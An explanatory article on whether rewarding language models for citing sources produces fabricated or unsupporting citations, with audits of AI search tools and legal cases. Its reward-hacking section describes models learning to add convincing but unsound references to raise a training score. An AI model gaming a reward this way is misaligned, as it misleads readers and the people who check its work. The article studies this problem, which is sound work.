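# How rewards for citing sources can produce fabricated and unsupporting citations

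## How models are rewarded for citing sources

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots and AI search engines run on language models, and their answers often cite sources such as web pages, court cases and journal articles. Some of these are *fabricated citations*, which refer to works that don't exist, and some are *unsupporting citations*, which refer to real works that don't back the statements beside them. Both look like good citations, so a reader has to look up the work to find out whether it exists, and read it to find out whether it supports the statement.

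One proposed explanation is that training contributes to fabricated and unsupporting citations. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an answer scores higher for having citations, the training contains a *citation reward*. If nobody checks the citations, an invented reference raises the score as much as a real one. Whether this happens, and how much of the problem it explains, depends on how the model is trained.

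### The stages of training

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. The result is a *base model*, which does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. A base model given half a bibliography will continue that too, in the right format. It will tend to produce the real next entry if it has memorized it, but otherwise its best guess is a plausible surname and year.

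All later training is called *post-training*. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If the examples end in references, the model's answers will too. The model can learn this with very little training. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind fine-tuned a 280-billion-parameter model to answer with a claim, a document title and a quotation. After 60 update steps, it produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time.

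Imitation shows a model what to write, but not which of two answers is better. For that, developers collect comparisons: an evaluator reads two answers to the same question and picks one. A *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra output layer, then learns to give each answer a number *r* such that

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects which one the reward model predicts evaluators will prefer. Suppose evaluators choose an answer with references over an otherwise equal one 73% of the time. The reward model fits those choices best by scoring the referenced answer one point higher, and it will also add that point when scoring answers no human has read. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable,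 usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Its effect on citations therefore depends on how the two answers differ. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset called Trust-Align, whose preferred answers cite retrieved documents properly and whose rejected answers may cite the wrong document or make things up. Training on these pairs pushes the model towards sound citation, but if the preferred answers merely had more footnotes, DPO would push it to add footnotes.

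In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. The standard cases are mathematics, where the program compares the final number with a known answer, and code, where it runs tests. One algorithm for this, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

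Sim and colleagues applied GRPO to citations, with eight answers per question. A statement containing the expected answer earned 0.5. If its citation was correct it earned another 0.5, and if the citation was wrong it lost 0.5, with an entailment model (one that predicts whether one text follows from another) doing the checking. So a correct statement with a good citation was worth 1, and the same statement with a bad one was worth nothing. If each answer holds one such statement, and four of the eight cite well and four badly, the average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The good answers get +1 and the bad ones −1. (The rewards for correct formatting cancel out when all eight answers are well formed.)

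Real models go through several of these stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Instruct, a recent open model, receives SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The makers of the leading commercial models publish much less. Lambert describes many rounds of training for these models, without full public details. Some newer recipes train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how much training rewarded citations, if at all, for most of the chatbots people use.

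### Citing from memory and citing from a page

A chatbot without search cites from memory. It generates the author, title and year token by token, like the rest of its text, without looking them up in a catalogue. The most probable tokens usually form the correct reference for a famous paper, but for an obscure one they may combine a real title with another work's authors, producing a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

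A model with *retrieval* first receives documents from a search engine or database, then cites those documents. This makes fabrication much less likely, and software can prevent most of what remains. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model a text-only web browser that recorded a quotation as a reference only if the words appeared on the open page. Menick and colleagues restricted their model's quotations to exact strings from the retrieved documents, because without this restriction the model got about a quarter of its quotations wrong, even after fine-tuning and with the documents in its input.

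Such restrictions cannot prevent a model from citing a real passage in the wrong place. Sim and colleagues note that even strong models misuse retrieved evidence, omit it or cite too much of it. An *existence check*, which looks up a reference to see whether the work is real, will catch most errors in citations made from memory but almost none of these. Detecting them requires a *support check*, in which a person or program compares the source with the statement.

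A model with search can still add a reference from memory unless the software prevents it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that commercial legal research tools still make mistakes even though they search a case-law database before answering.

### Where a citation reward can enter

Training can first reward citation through the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT has no explicit score, but choosing which answers the model should imitate has a similar effect. Menick and colleagues had a model write tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, asked human raters which were good, and kept about 5,000. To count as good, an answer had to be supported by its quotation. A team that kept any answer that looked well referenced would teach the model to produce answers that look that way, whether or not the sources support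 them.

The second way to reward models for citing sources is to use human votes. The two systems already mentioned are early examples, and both asked raters to consider whether the cited sources supported the claims.

Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers for WebGPT. A rater read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then said which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it. Raters did not have to do their own research, which would have been slow and subjective. For most of the project, the detailed steps were optional nine times out of ten, and the reward model was trained only on the final verdict. Unsupported claims were the first suggested criterion for that verdict, so support counted, but only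 as one factor in the overall choice. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the balance of evidence.

Menick and colleagues included more of the citation check in the reward for their system, GopherCite. Raters judged whether each response was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the response they preferred. The reward model learned from these preferences and, as a side task, from a label for responses that were both plausible and supported. The best versions earned that label on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of questions asking for explanations. The reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the document, so it could not detect a sentence taken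 out of context. GopherCite also showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because a document that supports a claim can itself be wrong or be about a fictional world.

AI judges increasingly replace human raters. A language model picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. He also describes AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. Human raters with a slight preference for footnotes will sometimes disagree with each other, whereas a judge model with the same preference may show it in comparison after comparison.

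The last route is a programmed reward, and its effect depends on what the program computes. The program can count references, which takes almost no computation, or look up each cited source in a database to check that it exists. It can also check whether the source supports the claim, as in the scheme of Sim and colleagues, which requires the source's text and a second model to read it. These three rewards might look much alike in a model's early training logs, since the number of citations could rise under any of them.

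### Reward hacking

Rewarding citations could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on the measured reward while doing worse on what the reward stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes a true reward, which captures what the designers want, from a proxy, which training actually optimizes. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the full range of possible behaviour, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless. Practically any citation reward is thus hackable in principle, but whether a model will learn to exploit it in a given training run needs separate evidence.

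Naboulsi applies the idea to citations, where an answer that looks sourced is the proxy for one that is sourced. Someone has to check the references to tell the two apart, and checking takes the most work. Answers with convincing references became more frequent because they scored higher. This can happen without the model intending to deceive or representing the difference between a real reference and a false one, and Naboulsi explicitly sets aside the question of whether it does either.

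*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when the optimized model earns less true reward than the model it started from. By this definition, a rise in unsound citations is not in itself proof of reward hacking, although the reward may still have caused the rise. Suppose a model gives one sound citation and no unsound ones per ten answers before training, and twelve sound and six unsound afterward. If a sound citation counts as +1 and an unsound one as −c, the true reward moves from 1 to 12 − 6c, which is a loss only if c exceeds about 1.8. A court filing surely warrants a higher c than that. A casual reading list perhaps does not, and there the same training would count as an improvement despite the added unsound citations.

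### The argument in four premises

The case that citation rewards produce fabricated and unsupporting citations comes down to four claims.

1. **Evaluators favour citations whether or not they support the text.** If human voters and AI judges reliably marked down bad references, the reward would already contain the check.
2. **Optimization against that preference makes unsound citation pay.** It has to be easier, or at least more profitable, for training to increase convincing references than to increase correct ones. A model that could find a good source every time would gain nothing by inventing one.
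3. **Trained models do cite unsoundly more often.** The comparison has to be with the same model before the training in question, since different models differ in too many other ways.
4. **Explanations other than the reward do not account for all of it.** A model may simply not know the reference, or it may be following an instruction to supply two sources when it knows of none.

The fourth claim, that the reward causes the bad citations, is the most important and the hardest to establish. Biased evaluators and a strong optimizer provide a mechanism, but its effect could be tiny, and a rise in bad citations after training could have another cause. Naboulsi compared open models before and after each stage of post-training, and he answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results. To show that the reward is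 the cause, someone has to change it during training and see whether the citations change too.

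## Invented, unsupporting and wrongly described sources

A fabricated citation is easy to tell from a real one when the details of the reference are all invented or all correct, but harder when only some are correct. A reference can misspell an author's name or give the wrong page number and still lead a reader to a real work.

### Wrong details and nonexistent works

A real paper cited with the wrong year is a wrongly described source. A reader who searches for the title will find the paper and can check the claim. Naboulsi counts a wrong year, journal or conference as an error in the details and treats the citation as real.

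A citation that gives a real title with another paper's authors is fabricated under the same rule, because no work has both that title and those authors. A citation that attaches a real identifier to the wrong work is also fabricated. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference whose link opens a real preprint with a different title and different authors. Someone who only clicks the link will think they have confirmed the reference.

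This line can look arbitrary, since a reader who finds the real title may have found the paper that was meant. Another of Ansari's examples is a borderline case. It cites a real paper on reasoning tests but leaves out two authors, adds one, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari includes it among 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Under Naboulsi's rule, it would probably count as real, because the title and most of the names still identify one paper.

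Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *CiteAudit*. They count a reference as fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year doesn't match the record, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints that later appeared in a journal. The choice of rule affects how automatic checkers rank as well as the headline rate. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested a range of checkers on 14 types of bad reference, and which checker came first depended on whether they counted real works with inaccurate details as errors.

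Courts also have to decide which citation errors count as fabrication. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, the magistrate judge Gabriel Gorenstein sanctioned a lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, over two briefs that cited nonexistent cases. In his order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, he counted as fabrication cases that nobody could find by name, and cases that weren't where Lindsay had placed them and had nothing to do with her point. He didn't count real, supporting cases cited with the wrong volume or page of the reporter (the published series in which decisions appear), or citations that were correct except for the case name. He also excluded cases on the right topic whose holdings Lindsay had completely mischaracterized, although he called such citations "grossly misleading".

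A citation with a real case name and a wrong reporter number can count as either invented or wrongly described, depending on what the case is about. Many case names are common enough that an invented one will sometimes match a real case by chance. If the real case also supports the lawyer's point, a chance match is much less likely, and the wrong number is probably a slip.

### Real sources that don't back the statement

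Readers can easily mistake a page on the right topic for one that supports the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) includes an answer which states that the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet and cites a NASA page. The page instead reports that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, so the citation is unsupporting.

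Correcting a fabricated citation can produce an unsupporting one. In a housing case published by the New York Courts, a lawyer cited a fictitious decision on when a tenancy becomes month-to-month. The real decision he later supplied was about whether tenants can waive their rights under rent stabilization rules, and it did not address his point. The replacement would still have scored better than the original on a check that only tests whether cited sources exist.

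A citation to a real case with an invented quotation also passes an existence check. The citation is unsupporting because the decision doesn't contain the words that the brief attributes to the court, even if it supports the legal point in other words. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a government lawyer had filed fabricated quotations and misstated holdings after failing to verify a draft written with AI. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such incidents, with separate labels for fabricated cases, false quotes and misrepresented cases. One Oregon brief from April 2026 contains one fabricated case, one false quote and three misrepresented cases.

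A report can describe a real law accurately and still apply it to a dispute that the law doesn't govern. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, therefore scores a citation on existence, fidelity and applicability.

### Scoring a whole answer

Liu and colleagues defined two scores for answers with several statements and citations:

citation recall = fully supported statements / all factual statements

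citation precision = (F + P) / N

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement on their own. *P* counts citations that support part of their statement, but only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Without *P*, an answer would lose points for combining two sources that each hold half of the evidence.

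Suppose a search engine answers a question about cycling with five factual sentences and six citations.

| Statement | Citations | Statement fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol | [a] covers the heart, [b] covers cholesterol | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It is easier on the knees than running | [c] supports all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
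| Commuters who cycle take fewer sick days | [d] supports all of it, [e] is about bicycle sales | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It improves sleep and memory | [f] covers sleep only | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most cities are adding bicycle lanes | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Precision is (2 + 2) / 6, or 67%. Adding four more irrelevant citations would leave recall at 60% but cut precision to 40%. Deleting the sentence about bicycle lanes would raise recall to 75% without improving the sources.

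Neither score distinguishes a fabricated source from a real one that doesn't support the claim. If [e] referred to a nonexistent work, both scores would stay the same. Scoring rules also differ on partial support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that credits any citation that supports part of its claim. Under that rule, [f] would also pass, bringing the total to five of the six citations.

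Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences because there is no agreed definition of a single claim. The sentence about sleep and memory therefore counts as one failure, although half of it has a source. If its two claims were scored separately, there would be one success and one failure.

### Counting by citation or by answer

Fabrication rates depend heavily on what the researcher counts. If each citation has probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with *n* citations contains at least one invention with probability

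1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer contains at least one invented citation is 40% with one citation, 64% with two and 92% with five. A model that starts citing more will therefore have more answers with an invented citation, even if each citation is as reliable as before. Naboulsi measures the share of answers that contain a fabrication, and he counts an answer without citations as free of fabrication. In his experiments, models averaged 0.87 citations per answer when the prompt only asked the question, and 1.48 when it also contained a *citation cue*, an instruction to supply sources. That difference alone could explain part of any increase in his per-answer rate.

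The formula overstates the effect when invented citations cluster. If a model invented every citation in 40% of its answers and none in the rest, 40% of answers would contain an invented citation, however many citations each answer had. Invented citations do cluster in published papers. The 100 that Ansari examined came from 53 papers, most of which had one or two, while a few had four to thirteen.

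Counting affected documents instead of fabricated references can also make a rare problem look more common. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference by early 2026. The audit covered about 97 million references, or 39 per paper. If each affected paper had one fabricated reference, roughly one reference in 11,000 would be fabricated.

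### How existence checks fail

An automatic existence check splits a reference into fields, searches databases for similar records and scores the best match. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large indexes of scholarly work, and used the score

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more meant that the work existed, a score below 0.60 meant that the reference was fabricated, and anything between was "unresolved".

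A reference to a real paper with a badly wrong year scores exactly 0.85 and passes. A reference that combines a real title with another paper's authors scores 0.80 if the year and venue are right, so it is left unresolved. Any reference with a perfectly matching title scores at least 0.60, so the program can never label it fabricated. When Zhao and colleagues checked 100 results by hand, 31 of the 32 references labelled as existing were real and 29 of the 33 labelled as fabricated were fabricated. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and the rest remained unclear. Dropping the unresolved references from a study would therefore hide many fabricated ones.

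A work may exist even if a search finds no record of it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that real references most often went unmatched because they cited non-academic sources or the software had parsed them incorrectly. Very new works may not be indexed yet, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes that a preprint and its published version can look like a mismatch. Scholarly indexes don't cover US court decisions, so Naboulsi looked cases up in CourtListener, a database of court records, and labelled those without a match as unverifiable. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five current tools and found the same parsing and coverage problems, along with inconsistent results.

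Language models are inconsistent at checking whether references are real. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 correct references from bibliographic databases as fake, but flagged 1,379 of 2,889 correct references collected from manuscripts and other scholarly sources, where formats are messier. Kim and colleagues found that database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references but also raised its share of false alarms from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

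False alarms matter most when fabrication is rare. Claude Opus 4.7, working without a database, caught 91% of the bad references in the same tests and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones. Among 10,000 references of which 100 are fabricated, those rates would give about 91 correct flags and 1,500 false ones. About one flag in 18 would be right, and a person would have to check all the flags.

### How support checks fail

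Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the source's text, which may be behind a paywall. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined has an AI judge award half credit when only the title is available. This is a weak test, since an invented reference usually has a suitable title too. A web page may also have contained the claim when the model read it but changed before anyone checked. A dead link may point to a page that has moved or one that never existed. A copy saved at the time of the answer would show whether the page existed and contained the claim, but readers rarely have one.

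A checker who has the source text still has to decide what counts as support. Liu and colleagues asked people whether they would accept the statement if it were prefaced with "according to" and the cited pages. Pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time. Agreement can be higher when the relevant passage is short and already picked out. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and an AI judge compared 70 clinical claims with verbatim quotations, and each pair of raters agreed on about 90% of the claims.

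Automatic checkers vary widely in how many citations they rate as unsupporting. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five of them on the same AI-written answers, and the share rated unsupporting ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 pairs labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supporting passages but also 46% of the unsupporting ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupporting passages but also 75% of the supporting ones. If used as a training reward, a checker as lenient as the first would often reward bad citations, while one as strict as the second would penalize most good ones. Combining checkers doesn't easily solve this, because they disagree about which citations to flag. Among the three checkers that gave graded scores, agreement on flags was 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 would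 mean identical flags.

### False statements and deception

Citation failures are different from false statements. An answer can correctly state that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain and then cite a paper that doesn't exist. An outdated page can also fully support a statement that is now false, and citing it will raise both recall and precision. Liu and colleagues used these scores to measure whether a reader can check a statement against its source, and did not try to judge whether the statements were true.

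A fabricated citation doesn't show that a model meant to deceive anyone, because you can't tell from the reference alone what the model represented as true. Ansari describes combinations of false details as deception strategies. But one of his examples, a nonexistent paper on depth estimation cited at NeurIPS, had also appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper, so the model may just have learned it from there.

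In the Fogarty case, Gorenstein found that Lindsay had acted in bad faith. He concluded that an AI program had generated the false citations, since she denied having human help and had no evidence that a legal database had supplied them. She had not checked the citations, never properly explained where they came from, and filed more false ones after the court questioned the first.

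## How often AI search answers cite pages that do not support them

AI search engines retrieve pages before they answer, so most of their bad citations should point to real pages that don't support the claim, and only a few should be fabricated. In early 2023, when these products were new, Liu and colleagues had people check the citations given by Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The study excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because they did not yet give in-line citations.

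### Four search engines in 2023

Each product received the same 1,450 questions. About half were old Google searches, some of which Wikipedia answers in a paragraph, some in a list or table, and some not at all. The rest were essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, debate topics written by a language model, how-to searches, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Some of the Reddit posts were only moments old, so no product could copy their replies.

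Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a screening test rated the answers. A worker first rated an answer's fluency and usefulness on five-point scales, then judged whether the citations in each sentence fully supported it and whether each cited page gave full, partial or no support. This took about four minutes per answer.

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their statement (citation precision). Results varied widely by product. The last column below is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a statement's wording matches the passage that supports it.

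| Product | Recall | Precision | Usefulness (1 to 5) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

About one in ten of Bing Chat's citations did not support the statement they were attached to, compared with more than one in three of YouChat's. YouChat also lowers the average recall, which is 65% without it. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the others declined almost none, but skipping questions did not give it better scores.

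Answers to harder questions had worse citations. Recall was 63.4% for Google searches with a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% for All Souls essay questions, and precision fell from 77.4% to 67.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends on what the search returns. If no page answers the question, the model writes an answer anyway, and parts of it have no source.

### Precise citations and useful answers

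Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest rating. Across the four products, citation precision and usefulness ratings had a correlation of −0.96.

Liu and colleagues think copying explains this. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. One All Souls question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from them, so its citations were precise but its answer was little help. A product that departs further from its sources can write something more relevant, but with less support from them. Consistent with this, products whose wording was closer to their sources had higher citation precision, with a correlation of 0.80.

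Both correlations use only four points, one per product. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between precision and usefulness is still negative, at about −0.8. But the correlation between copying and precision turns negative, at about −0.4, because Perplexity copied least and had the most precise citations of the remaining three. The copying explanation therefore depends heavily on Bing Chat. The top and bottom products differed in usefulness by only 0.28 points, and people may have preferred YouChat's answers for some unrelated reason.

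If the relation is real, it matters for training, because developers turn ratings like these into rewards. The workers rated usefulness before they judged the citations, so they were not choosing bad citations over good ones. But they gave the highest rating to a product that left almost nine in ten statements without full support. A reward model trained on their ratings would have little basis for rewarding support, and might push a model away from its sources. This pressure differs from that of a reward for citing sources. Votes between pairs of answers, such as those on the comparison site Search Arena, are better evidence of whether people reward citations themselves.

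### Links that lead nowhere

Some AI products that can search the web still give links that don't work. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). It gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

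For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, staff checked all 1,600 answers from AI search tools by hand and found more than 60% wrong, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Over the 200 questions, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers had broken or made-up links. The other tools gave such links far less often.

The Tow Center did not separate invented links from links to pages that had moved. But Grok often gave a bad link even when it named the right article. Google could still find those articles, so few of them had probably moved.

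Wrong attribution was also common. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts. These errors resemble unsupporting citations, although the task was to identify a source, not to support a claim.

A tool's error rate in this test also depends on how often it declines to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. ChatGPT never declined, misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

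Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, found similar faults when he used seven chatbots as his news source for a month. Every day he asked each of them for Quebec's five most important stories, with the specific URL of at least one article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that he collected 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article, 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. In 18% of cases the chatbot had made up a source or linked to something other than a news site, such as a government page. Of the 311 links to articles, only 142 (46%) matched the chatbot's summary. His prompt asked for a link with every story, so the chatbots were instructed to supply one even when they had found no suitable article.

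### Real pages without the claim

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger news test in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions and rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The assistants were using reporting from the journalists' own organizations, so the journalists knew the material well but also had a stake in the outcome.

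In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average without Gemini was 18%.

These rates cover more than unsupporting citations. An answer could fail because its source did not contain the claim, because it had no source, or because it described its sourcing wrongly. The companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links as a separate fault, but the 31% combines all of these problems.

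When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment it described was satire. The question included a request to use Radio France sources where possible, and all the broadcasters added similar requests for their own material, which may have encouraged such attributions.

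The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any type fell from 51% to 37%. In January 2026 a Polish readership research group presented a repeat of the international test, with similar results according to Markowska (2026) in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. Advanced Television's July report on the EBU's demand for enforceable rules, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cites the 2025 figures.

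*Deep research* products run many searches and write a long report, which leaves more room for unsupporting citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search and deep-research products on 303 questions. More than half were debate questions worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in various fields. GPT-5 then made about 80,000 judgments comparing the statements in each answer with the pages it listed.

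OpenAI's GPT-5 deep research did best, with 79% of its citations supporting their statements. The share was 72% for YouChat's deep research, 62% for Copilot's, 58% for Perplexity's and either 50% or 40% for Gemini's (the paper gives both figures). Three ordinary search engines fell between 40% and 68%, and GPT-5 with ordinary search came last with 31%. Since OpenAI's products came both first and last, GPT-5 was not simply favouring its own maker. Even the best product produced many bad citations because its reports were long. An average report had about 142 statements and 200 citations, about 40 of which would not support their statements.

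Venkit and colleagues also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed pages supported, even counting pages the answer did not cite for that statement. It ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research to 97.5% for Perplexity deep research. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the 58% above, which implies that three or four of the roughly six citations in its average report supported their statements. Both figures can be right if nearly all of those supporting citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant to the question, but an error in sorting the statements seems at least as likely.

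Other tests of deep research give higher and lower scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's product to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, built from 100 real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Neither benchmark checks whether the cited links exist.

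A test called SourceCheckup compared statements in models' medical answers with the sources cited for them. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model could retrieve documents.

### Which figures can be compared

| Audit | Sample | Judge | Invented or dead links | Real pages that don't support the text |
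|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 products, 1,450 questions each | Crowd workers | Not separated | 10% to 36% of citations, by product |
| CJR | 8 products, 200 excerpts each | Tow Center staff | 154 for Grok 3; over half of Gemini's answers | Not separated; DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times |
| Futurism, on Roy's test | 7 products, 839 links | Roy | 140 dead, 239 incomplete | 169 of 311 working links didn't fully match |
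| EBU and BBC | 4 products, 2,709 answers | Journalists | Part of the sourcing figure | 31% of answers had some significant sourcing problem |
| Venkit and colleagues | 9 products, 303 questions each | GPT-5 | Excluded if unreadable | 21% to 69% of citations, by product |

Most of these percentages have different denominators. The EBU and BBC counted answers, so an answer with ten citations could fail because of one bad one. Medical reviewers sometimes count sources. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* counted each source once, however often ChatGPT cited it, and graded it on all the claims attached to it. A page that supports four claims but not a fifth would get partial credit under that method, whereas citation precision would count four successes and one failure.

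Only Liu and colleagues and Venkit and colleagues measured roughly the same thing, the share of citations that support their statement (precision). Precision was lower in 2025 than in 2023, but this may not mean that search engines got worse, because the studies used different methods. Venkit and colleagues asked proportionally far more debate questions, which also had below-average precision in 2023. They gave no credit when two pages supported a statement only in combination, and they used GPT-5 instead of human judges.

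The change of judge alone could move the result by many points. On 100 test cases, GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones. Suppose 80% of a product's citations support their statements. A judge that rejects 15% of the good citations and accepts 15% of the bad ones would have about that correlation with the truth, and would report a support rate of 71%. A judge that rejects only 3% of the good ones but accepts 44% of the bad ones would have the same correlation and report 86%.

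Venkit and colleagues could not open about 15% of the links, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left them out when measuring accuracy. Any invented links would be in that group, so readers can learn almost nothing about fabrication from the published accuracy.

Comparisons within one audit are safer, since every product was tested with the same questions and judge, but small gaps between products may still be due to chance. The Tow Center asked each question once and warned that a second run would probably give different answers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that earlier work on citation quality, including Liu and colleagues', does not measure how much the cited sources change between runs. The best evidence here of change over time is the BBC's comparison of its own two rounds, which shows improvement.

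### Several causes for the same numbers

A low support rate shows that a company released a product with this fault, but it doesn't show what the company rewarded in training. Poor retrieval could produce the same rate without any citation reward. In the 2023 test, the same four products cited worse on questions that had no direct answer on the web, although their training was the same for every question.

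A product may also cite pages it could not read. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, and a model that receives only a headline or a search snippet has to guess at the rest. But blocking doesn't fully explain the poor results in the Tow Center's test. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which still declined more questions than any other tool. Ten allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

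Errors in summarizing can also produce unsupported citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents and scored whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether those pages supported the claims. When the agents searched more, factual accuracy fell while the scores for working links and relevant pages held steady, which the paper attributes to information overload. Training may affect how well a model handles many documents, but the rewards used in training were already fixed, so they can't by themselves explain why the same model does worse with more documents.

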